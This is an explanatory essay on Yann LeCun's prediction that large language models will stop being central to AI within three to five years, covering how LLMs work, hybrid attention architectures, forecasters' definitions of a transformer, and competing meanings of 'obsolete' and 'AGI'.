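# Will large language models become obsolete as a route to general intelligence, and how can such a prediction be tested?

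## Large language models and the prediction that they will be replaced

On 23 January 2025, Yann LeCun told an audience at Davos, where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting, that large language models (LLMs) would soon go out of use. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. LLMs are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they produce text by predicting it one piece at a time.

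In the transcript published as Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025), an audience member asks whether anyone has a mental model of where AI will be in five years. LeCun gives the current paradigm a shelf life of "probably three to five years". He adds that within five years "nobody in their right mind will use them anymore", referring to large language models, or "at least not as kind of the central component of an AI system". Counted from the day he spoke, the three to five years end between January 2028 and January 2030.

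Without the qualifier, LeCun would be wrong if even a few sensible people still used a chatbot in 2030, but with it he could be right even if LLMs survived in enormous numbers as parts of something else. The records of the session differ on this point. The World Economic Forum's own transcript splits the sentence in two and gives the second half as "It is not as kind of the central component of any AI system", which makes no sense where it stands. This is probably a mishearing, since the same transcript has a "financial model" that is "trading on 20 trillion tokens" where LeCun was plainly talking about a foundation model and its training. Trade press reports also include the qualifier, for instance AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). It seems safe to take the qualified sentence as the prediction. Later in the session LeCun said,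 with no qualifier, that LLMs are "not going to be with us five years from now", but he introduced that remark with "as I said", which suggests he was shortening his earlier statement rather than making a bolder one.

He also said that if the plan he and his colleagues were working on succeeded on the timetable they hoped for, there would be systems of a completely different paradigm within three to five years. Strictly, this condition applies only to the arrival of the new systems, but people seldom give up a useful tool before a better one exists, so the obsolescence of the old systems depends on it too. This makes the prediction harder to test than the headlines suggested, since the condition would go unmet if research at one laboratory were slow. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue the programme.

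He argued that LLMs lack four abilities he considered essential to intelligent behaviour: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and complex planning. He still said that Meta should keep pushing them. He has not stressed all four points equally. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that LLMs do very well in programming and mathematics, and based his case mainly on their lack of understanding of the physical world, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

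This debate mixes two claims. Displacement is the claim that another kind of model will take the place of LLMs in the most capable or most used systems. Insufficiency is the claim that LLMs by themselves will never reach general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across the range of cognitive tasks. LeCun holds both, and at Davos he made both in a single answer, saying that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. He gave a date only for displacement. By July 2025, according to the summary of another public conversation in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he was explaining that by "dead end" he meant that LLMs are useful tools but will not reach human-level AI. Someone could accept this second claim and still expect LLMs to remain the most used software in the world.

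### How a language model is made and used

An LLM reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The network turns every token into a long list of numbers so that it can do arithmetic on text.

Given the unfinished sentence "The ice cubes in the hot tea slowly", the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.7 for "melted", 0.1 for "dissolved", and almost 0 for "Tuesday". A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same procedure produces limericks and computer programs. LeCun gave much the same description at Davos and thought it explained the method's success. Nobody can know which word will come next, but the dictionary is finite, so a system can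 assign a probability to each word in it. He saw no equivalent for video, because there are too many possible next frames to list.

To assign good probabilities, the network must relate words to one another, often across long stretches of text. Most LLMs do this with a transformer, a network design from 2017 that uses an operation called attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights and uses the result to update its representation of the current token. When the network processes "slowly" in the example, it might give large weights to "ice" and "hot" and a weight near zero to "the". A large model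 repeats this operation in dozens of layers, with further computation in between.

The numbers that govern this process, called parameters or weights, come first from pretraining. The model predicts each token in a vast body of existing text from the tokens before it. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the next word is "melted" and the model gave it a probability of 0.7, the penalty is about 0.36. At a probability of 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of parameters to lower the average penalty. LeCun put the training data of a typical model in early 2025 at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, close to all the publicly available text on the internet, which would take a person several hundred thousand years to read. He found that a four-year-old has taken in about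 the same number of bytes through the eyes. Nobody programs in facts about ice. The network learns to encode information about ice because doing so makes text about ice easier to predict, and how much it can learn this way is a large part of the dispute.

A model that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may produce five more, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests paired with good replies, which is called instruction training. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from automatically checking whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning matters to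 the argument because it goes beyond imitation and can lead the model to ways of solving a problem that nobody wrote down for it.

Much recent reinforcement learning trains a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so a hard problem can get more computation than an easy one. "Reasoning models" are LLMs trained heavily in this way.

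Finally, developers put the model inside a program that carries out the model's instructions, such as a web search or a computer command, and feeds the results back as text. A model that runs in such a loop, with tools, memory and a goal, is an agent. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, describes the step from chatbot to agent as closing the loop, meaning that the system acts, observes what happened and adapts. An agent can save notes to a file and read them later. But its weights usually do not change after training, so the network learns nothing lasting from the work. Researchers call the ability to keep learning in this way continual learning.

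### Three positions and a fourth

LeCun knew about the additions when he spoke in January 2025, though several were much less developed then. He described them as attempts to "bolt some warts" onto LLMs and said the missing abilities would have to come in some other way. Others think the additions supply most of what was missing.

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, sorts the field into three camps. On the scaling view, current architectures may be enough, given more computing power, more data and better training. The reasoning-model view keeps these architectures as the base and relies on longer chains of thought and reinforcement learning for further progress. Supporters of the world-model view want to change the base itself. LeCun, in a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*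 (2026), defined a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A system with such a model can plan by predicting the results of actions before taking them. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also wants a different base, but his reason is that intelligence has to learn from its own experience.

The first two camps are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the best-known defender of scaling. When an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast said in February 2026 that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law, Amodei replied that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017, which he calls the "Big Blob of Compute", and that it was never specifically about language models. He can therefore treat reinforcement learning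 as further scaling, while a stricter believer in pretraining would have to treat it as a concession. The difference hardly matters for LeCun's prediction, since both camps keep the LLM at the centre.

Chang himself takes a fourth position. He accepts LeCun's diagnosis that today's models are fast pattern-completers but denies that this makes them a dead end. He argues that they lack a layer on top that selects the relevant patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, keeps a record of commitments and decides when to stop. He does not think that reasoning training supplies this layer, and cites his own tests, in which OpenAI's more capable GPT-5 models were more likely to give in to users. Those tests come from the framework he recommends, so they carry limited weight. His position is still worth including because it holds that language models are insufficient on their own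 but will not be replaced.

### Davos, a year later

In January 2026 three of the main figures were in Davos again. Amodei shared a stage with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for his work on protein structure. LeCun spoke separately at the AI House.

Amodei based his forecast on a feedback loop in which models that are good at programming and AI research help build the next generation, which is better at both. He said that some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code themselves and that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. He expected chip manufacture and training time to slow the loop somewhat, but he still thought AI better than humans at everything might be one to two years away, perhaps a little longer. He found it very hard to see how it could take more than a few years. Kahn (2026), in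 *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported the point about programmers as a flat prediction, though Amodei hedged it more in the transcript.

Hassabis agreed that the loop might work in programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the output quickly. He doubted it would work as easily in the natural sciences, where someone has to run the experiment, and he thought posing a good question was much harder than answering one. He kept to his estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, although he also spoke of five to ten years. At another event he said that the missing abilities were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning, and that one or two more breakthroughs might supply them.

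Kahn reports that LeCun called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" and said that LLMs had succeeded because "language is easy". Systems that can pass the bar exam have not led to domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves everywhere. LeCun also could not imagine how agents could be reliable without being able to predict the consequences of their actions.

Hassabis and LeCun differ more than Kahn's article suggests when it groups them as experts who deny that LLMs are a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis's list of gaps overlaps heavily with LeCun's four abilities, but Hassabis was talking about additions to systems like the ones he builds, while LeCun wants a different foundation. Hassabis also left open that self-improvement might be enough on its own, with world models and continual learning needed if it was not. Some of the gap between Hassabis's and Amodei's dates arises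 because they are forecasting different things. Hassabis requires every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and he counts working robots as well. Amodei's earlier forecast was for a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, a demanding standard that does not obviously include physical tasks such as clearing a table.

The answer affects investment, forecasts of general intelligence and safety research. The largest technology companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to AI infrastructure, and Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's view that even a slight miscalculation in such spending could ruin his company. LeCun told his audience at Brown that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". He too now has a financial stake in the outcome, since investors have put more than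 $1 billion into AMI Labs. Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive also depend on whether LLMs can reach it. Hassabis had shortened his to two to three years by October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), while LeCun said in April that the best one could hope for within five years was to be on a good path. The question is perhaps most awkward for safety research, much of which consists of training LLMs to behave well and studying what goes on inside them. LeCun considers LLMs intrinsically unsafe, because training is the only means of controlling them and unusual inputs can undo it, and he expects their successors to have guardrails built in. Some of the present safety work will soon concern a superseded kind of machine if he is right about the date. If Amodei is right, researchers may have only a year or two to finish their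 work on the machines that will matter most.

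## What counts as a large language model

LeCun's deadline is of little use unless people can agree, in 2028 or 2030, on whether the leading systems are still large language models. They cannot decide this from the name alone. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that LLMs "have little to do with language" and carry the name for historical reasons (reposted in Willison, 2024). They model streams of tokens, which could equally represent patches of an image, bits of sound or a robot's choices of action. Karpathy suggested "Autoregressive Transformers" as a better name, which refers to the way they build a text one token at a time.

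People who say "LLM" usually mean a model with four features: it learned from text, it was trained mainly to predict the next token, its network is a transformer, and it works more or less on its own, with no search engine, long-term memory or other programs around it. GPT-3 had all four in 2020. Hardly any leading system does now, and a system can lose some of these features while keeping others.

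A prediction can therefore be right about one feature of large language models and wrong about another. If another network design replaced the transformer by 2030, the new networks might still learn from the same text by the same method. LeCun may be right that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, but that would not rule out a model that also learns from video. A critic may be correct that a model makes mistakes in long multiplication on its own, even though the product people use gets the answers right by calling a calculator.

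The training objective seems closest to what defines an LLM. *Large Language Models* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes next-token prediction as the core method of LLMs. The probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on, so a model that predicts each next token well is also a model of whole texts. None of the four missing abilities that LeCun listed at Davos was about attention in particular, so for his prediction it makes sense to count as an LLM any network first trained to predict tokens in a large body of text, whatever layers it has.

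### Why attention is expensive, and what can replace it

The layers still matter, because many forecasts are about transformers and because the layers are changing quickly. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons in each attention operation, and a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion, or 10,000 times as many. The program also stores every token's key and value for later use in a key-value cache, which grows with each token. Gwern, an independent writer who compiled a long bibliography of attempts to limit this growth, points out that a single picture of 256 by 256 pixels is already a sequence of 65,536 items.

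Linear attention avoids the growing cache by removing the exponential from ordinary attention. Ordinary attention exponentiates each match between a query and a key before turning the matches into weights, so the network has to keep every key. Without the exponential, the output for a query q is the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all earlier tokens i. This sum equals Sq, where S is a single matrix, the sum of all the products vᵢkᵢᵀ. The network can therefore add each token's product to S and then discard that token's key and value.

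Suppose each key and each value is a list of 128 numbers. The cache then grows by 256 numbers per token, while S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers however long the text is. The cache is larger than S after 64 tokens, and by 100,000 tokens it holds 25.6 million numbers.

Plain linear attention only ever adds, so old and new information pile up in the same table. Gated DeltaNet corrects this, and Alibaba's Qwen team explains how in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). For each new token, the layer first shrinks the old table by a factor α between 0 and 1. It looks up what the table now returns for the new key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes a fraction β of the difference back under the same key:

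S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

If a text sets a meeting for Tuesday and later moves it to Friday, simple addition would leave a mix of both days, whereas this rule can mostly overwrite Tuesday. α and β depend on the current token, so the network learns in training when to forget and how strongly to write. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refines the rule by giving each row of the table its own forgetting rate. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

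State-space layers come from control theory, which describes a system by a hidden state that changes over time. At each token, the layer computes a new state, h_new = Ah + Bx, from the old state h and the input x, and then outputs Ch. Early versions used the same A and B for every token. Mamba, from 2023, makes them depend on the input, so the layer can retain a name and ignore a filler word. As with linear attention, memory use stays constant and computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The two families also overlap mathematically, and Mamba-2 aimed to unify them. *Mamba-3* (2026) adds complex numbers to the state, among other changes, and reports a better trade-off between quality and efficiency than earlier models of this type. This comparison covers other efficient designs but not full attention.

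All the layers that need less computation than attention can lose details from a long input. Suppose a model reads a phone book of ten thousand names and is then asked for one number. An attention layer can look back at the right line, but a fixed-size table must already have stored that line along with all the others, since any of them might be needed. Josh Alman and Hantao Yu proved in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) that for some tasks no design avoids this kind of loss. One such task is finding the most similar pair in a collection of documents. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can do it, but no method whose running time grows substantially more slowly than the square of the input size can. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

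*Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives to the transformer's standard attention layers, concludes that these designs share most of the transformer's theoretical limits and add some more. They offer greater efficiency rather than new abilities. There is little reason to expect a change of layers alone to supply the understanding of the physical world or the planning that LeCun finds missing.

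### Hybrids in use

A hybrid architecture keeps some attention layers for looking up information and uses linear layers, which need less compute, for the rest. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers also help construct the query that the attention layers use to search.

The Qwen team trained three models of 25 billion parameters on the same schedule, 400 billion tokens of short texts followed by 80 billion tokens of longer ones. One model used full attention in every layer. The other two were hybrids that used it in one layer out of four. One hybrid used Gated DeltaNet in the remaining layers, and the other used attention restricted to a window of 128 tokens. Across nine benchmarks, the full-attention model averaged 49.87%, the window hybrid 51.15% and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid 53.81%. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except one programming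 test. *Kimi Linear*, the report on an experimental Moonshot model from October 2025, also describes a hybrid outperforming full attention under matched conditions. These results suggest that hybrids need not sacrifice performance to save compute, but both come from companies with a stake in the design, and the Qwen team warns that its benchmarks do not show which component caused each gain.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) uses especially few attention layers. Its 8-billion-parameter version has 4 out of 52, but 24 of the others are feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, so the fairer count is 4 out of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. Nvidia kept to this approach in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), and reports that the models produce text faster than transformers of similar size on typical reasoning tasks. Many other developers have settled on three less resource-intensive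 layers for each attention layer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, equal numbers would waste memory and a ratio of seven to one would hurt recall. Alibaba adopted a mix of Gated DeltaNet and full attention with Qwen3-Next in 2025, and *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) gives the exact layer counts for a recent successor, Qwen3.8-27B. The largest example is the model in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

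| Model | Year | Layers that look back at individual tokens | Layers with a fixed-size state | Share that look back | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 2025 | 4 | 24 (Mamba-2) | 14% | *Nemotron-H* |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 2025 | 10 | 54 (Mamba-2) | 16% | *Nemotron-H* |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 (KDA) | 25% | Fichtl and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 24 | 69 (KDA) | 26% | Moonshot AI |
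| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 16 | 48 (Gated DeltaNet) | 25% | *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* |

These designs have spread quickly. In mid-2023 Gwern judged that none of the many proposed variants had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. On 2 October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues checked the public leaderboards of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the better of two answers. They found no model in the top ten known to use an alternative architecture, and only one in the top thirty of any list. By 13 May 2026 they had added an update reporting that hybrids had reached the top five for web development and the top twenty for text. Their examples mostly mixed full attention with attention to selected or nearby tokens, which departs much less from the transformer than a state-space layer does.

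A newer count, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), separates these kinds across 58 releases whose designs are public. Hybrids in the broad sense made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to 22 September. The paper also examines eleven of the best open-weight models on that date. Five had layers with a fixed-size state, and all eleven kept some way of accessing individual earlier tokens. Kimi K3, one of the five, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it came out in July 2026, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol (i-SCOOP, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the layer designs of their flagship models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the very best systems are also hybrids.

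A hybrid model with few attention layers is still an LLM. It learns by next-token prediction from the same kind of text as a pure transformer, and a user could not tell the two apart except perhaps by price. Hybrids are already good evidence for the prediction that pure transformers will be replaced, but they don't support LeCun's prediction that LLMs will become obsolete.

### Two written definitions of a transformer

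Forecasters have had to put such judgements in writing. For example, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, counts a model as a transformer if attention performs the majority of its "inter-token information mixing". A hybrid counts if attention has more than half the parameters in the relevant layers. If the design is secret, the model is classified by how its developer markets it.

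This criterion is less precise than it looks because it depends on which layers are called attention. The rules accept linear attention but not recurrence or state-space operations, and they exclude Mamba and RWKV by name. Kimi K3 passes easily because its KDA layers are a form of linear attention, while Nemotron-H almost certainly fails. But KDA is also a recurrence, and the latest RWKV updates its state with a variant of the delta rule that KDA uses. Two networks that do nearly the same computation can therefore be classified differently because their inventors chose different names.

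Counting parameters is also only one way to measure a majority. *What Broke & Why* reports that removing the linear-attention layers from Qwen3.5 multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing the full-attention layers multiplied it by about 82. The comparison is uneven because the network has three times as many linear-attention layers, but if linear attention did not count as attention, it would be odd to call attention the network's main mechanism.

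Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, used a looser definition when he asked readers for forecasts in November 2024. His question, preserved in Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, is whether the best AI system in 2027 or 2030 will be "recognizable as (a slight modification of)" the LLMs of 2024. A system qualifies if its core idea would look like an improved version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Diffusion and state-space models count as new architectures.

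LLaDA 2.0, an open model with 100 billion parameters that generates text by diffusion, falls into different categories under the two definitions. It starts with a stretch of blanks and fills them in over several passes, working on many positions at once, and it can use words on both sides of a gap. In training, developers hide some of the tokens in a text and the network learns to restore them. LLaDA does this with ordinary attention layers, so it is a transformer under Manifold's definition. Under Carlini's it is something new, although the wording, "diffusion, state-space, or other models that are not transformers", leaves a little room for argument because LLaDA is both a diffusion model and a transformer. Diffusion is a way of generating text and a transformer is a kind of network, but popular accounts often confuse the two. For example, genfutures contrasts text diffusion with transformers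 in *The Post-Transformer Era*.

LLaDA is harder to classify as an LLM than any hybrid because it drops next-token prediction. It should still count as one in judging LeCun's prediction, because it learns about the world by guessing missing words in text and has no more contact with physical objects than GPT-3 had. But if diffusion models prevailed, that would weaken the common objection that LLMs cannot plan ahead because they write strictly from left to right. This has not happened so far. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, puts LLaDA 2.0 on a par with Qwen3 30B, a much smaller conventional model, and expects Google's Gemini Diffusion to be valued for its speed.

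Other written versions set the boundary differently. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* counts diffusion as a real change, along with any "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components, which might include Nemotron-H. It excludes mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead on most language benchmarks in 2027, but the summary in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* does not define "Transformer-like". All of these would need changes to test LeCun's prediction, because the joint-embedding models he favours can themselves use transformer layers, so he could be proved right while transformers were still dominant.

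### Images, rewards, robots and proof checkers

The remaining hard cases concern the data, the training objective and the surrounding system. Kimi K3 is a single model that takes in text, images and video. In systems of this kind, an encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the main network handles much as it handles words. According to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained the encoder from scratch through next-token prediction, so even its image processing was learned by predicting tokens. Kimi K3 is still an LLM in the ordinary sense, but it was not trained on text alone, so its successes and failures are weak evidence about the limits of text. Whether training on video in this way can teach a model physics is a separate question, because a network can learn to describe a falling cup without learning to predict where the pieces will go.

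Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear whether a model is an LLM, because after enough of it, the model's probabilities are no longer estimates of what a person would write next. This stage was small for DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that drew wide attention in January 2025. Raschka puts its cost at $294,000, on top of roughly $5 million for the base model. Even if a laboratory reversed those proportions, the result would still be an LLM if the network was first trained to predict text, as happens in practice, and still worked by producing tokens. The label is misleading only when someone uses it to explain what the model can do. If such a system reached general intelligence, that would refute the claim that LLMs cannot get there, but it would not show that imitating text was enough. A network trained on rewards alone, with no pretraining on text, would not be an LLM.

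A robot can run on a language model in at least two ways. A developer can divide the range of each joint into, say, 256 positions, assign a token to each position, and train the model to output the right movement tokens when given a camera image and a spoken request. Karpathy's remark about action choices fits this case, and the robot's controller is then an LLM with extra data. Alternatively, the language model only turns "clear the table" into a goal, and a separate world model plans the movements. That robot still contains an LLM, but it fits LeCun's qualified sentence, which requires only that the LLM no longer be the central component. To tell the two designs apart, an examiner would have to find out which part plans the movements.

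A language model paired with a proof checker is a hard case for the fourth feature. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and a conventional program checks every step. If a step fails, the program returns an error message and the model tries again. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, would call this combination neurosymbolic, because it joins a neural network to a program that manipulates symbols by fixed rules. That description is fair, but the forecasters' rules still treat the system as primarily an LLM. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) allows an AI system to search the internet and run programs, provided no human helps. Manifold's question about the first AGI classifies a system by the model that does most of the reasoning and planning, which here is the language model, since the checker never proposes a step.

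A success by an LLM paired with a proof checker counts against displacement, because the LLM is still central to the system. It does not refute the strict form of insufficiency, which concerns LLMs alone, and Marcus could reasonably cite it as support. But if developers use the checker only in training, to reward correct proofs, and the finished model works without it, the credit for a correct proof belongs to the LLM, because the checker was part of how the model learned, like the text.

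## What "obsolete as a route to general intelligence" can mean

Even people who agree on what counts as an LLM can read LeCun's prediction differently, because "obsolete" has at least five meanings. The strongest is that nobody will use LLMs at all, as happened with the slide rule, which engineers gave up within about a decade of the first pocket calculators. A second is that LLMs will survive but stop being the central component, like the ordinary processors in an AI data centre, which still load data and start jobs while graphics chips do nearly all the arithmetic. A third is that LLMs will stay in wide use after other systems have overtaken them in ability. Jet engines beat piston engines for speed and altitude in the 1940s, yet most small private planes still have piston engines.

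The other two meanings are weaker than the word "obsolete" suggests. LLMs could stop improving and still be the best option available, just as the bicycle has kept much the same frame for more than a century without becoming obsolete. Some people also call LLMs obsolete because they think LLMs cannot reach general intelligence, but that is a claim that LLMs are insufficient. A technology can be insufficient for general intelligence without being obsolete, as spreadsheets are.

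At Davos, LeCun started with the first meaning, then weakened his claim to the second with the words "at least". Even the second claim is incomplete, because he did not say which AI systems he meant. Suppose that in 2030 the best robots and research systems plan with world models and use an LLM only to talk, while a billion people still write their emails with an ordinary chatbot. His prediction would then hold for the most capable systems but not for the most widely used ones.

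### Displaced, insufficient, both or neither

LeCun thinks LLMs are insufficient for general intelligence and expects them to be displaced. Amodei thinks further scaling will be enough and doesn't expect LLMs to be displaced. Chang considers LLMs insufficient on their own but would keep them as the store of patterns beneath a coordination layer.

The remaining combination, in which LLMs could reach general intelligence but something else displaces them first, has no well-known defender, though it is easy to imagine. Suppose a laboratory could reach general intelligence by spending $500 billion on a larger LLM, and a rival gets there first with a world model for $50 billion. The laboratory would cancel the LLM even though it would have worked. Steamships similarly took over the Atlantic passenger trade from sailing ships, which had carried passengers across for more than three centuries.

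If another approach displaced LLMs first, nobody would learn whether LLMs were sufficient, because nobody would pay to build the one that could settle the question. Many people would probably treat the displacement as proof that LLMs were insufficient, and would credit LeCun for an argument that had never been tested. People could just as easily make the opposite mistake if LLMs still dominate in 2030. That would show that nothing better had arrived, but not that LLMs can reach general intelligence.

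### LLMs alone, as a part, or as the researchers

"Route" is ambiguous too. In the narrowest sense, an LLM alone becomes generally intelligent through more of the training developers already use. In a looser sense, LLMs are one part of a system whose other parts do what LLMs cannot. LLMs could also do the research that leads to general intelligence, even if the resulting machine works in a completely different way.

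When LeCun said at Davos that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI, he was denying that LLMs are a route to general intelligence in the narrowest sense, but he has left room for them as a component. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) expect progress from specialised modules that developers combine, and they reject "one paradigm to rule them all". They apply this objection to the world models they favour as well as to LLMs.

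Sutton makes a more fundamental objection, that an intelligent system has to learn from its own experience. If he is right, a network that starts by imitating text is the wrong foundation, and adding modules to it will not help. But LLMs could still write the code for the kind of learner he wants.

The laboratories' statements cover all the senses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model it released in September 2026, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and credits no new kind of component. This fits the narrowest sense if reinforcement learning counts as part of making an LLM. When Hassabis spoke of one or two further breakthroughs, he was mostly describing LLMs as part of a larger system. Amodei's forecast at Davos depended heavily on LLMs as researchers, because the feedback loop in AI research made his dates so early.

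*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input "Recursive AI". It lists this separately from general intelligence and allows that it could come earlier or later. LeCun's concession in Seoul that LLMs do very well in programming and mathematics matters most here, because AI research consists largely of the two. If LLM agents designed a generally intelligent successor that was not an LLM, LeCun would be right about both displacement and insufficiency, but the companies that had invested in LLMs would also be right that LLMs were a route to general intelligence.

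### What would count as success

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in a little-noticed article on military technology. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, independently suggested it as the title of a book. The book's contributors wanted a name for machines with general abilities, because by then people called even spam filters artificial intelligence.

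Goldfeder and colleagues sort the later definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by which tasks count: all possible ones, all important ones, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. François Chollet's definition, for instance, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system could know a great deal and still do badly.

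Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The group of 33 includes Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and Gary Marcus. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. They took ten broad abilities from it, gave each one 10 points, and described tasks for each, many adapted from tests for people. A system that scores all 100 points would be an AGI.

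| Ability | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
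| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Judge whether a video is physically plausible | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly; draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These are still the newest official scores. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57% is not a reliable measure of what the best systems can do now.

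The total score can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and none for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the scores so that strong abilities compensate less for weak ones. In the extreme case, it uses a geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, and GPT-5 would get zero because one of its scores is zero.

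Whether an LLM can meet this definition depends largely on whether memory outside the network counts. An agent that saves notes on last weekend's film could answer a question about it today. Hendrycks and colleagues regard most such arrangements as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. They suggest that real long-term memory might take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. On that view, a conventional LLM with fixed weights cannot reach 100 points, and the definition comes close to assuming that LLMs are insufficient. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that the definition also leaves out the ability to act autonomously and does not settle whether answering when prompted is enough.

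It also gives little weight to LeCun's main complaint. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills such as handling objects because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". They connect Meta's work on world models with spotting implausible videos, but that task is only one of five perception tasks that together are worth 4 points. A system could therefore score above 90 and still lack most of what LeCun means by understanding the physical world.

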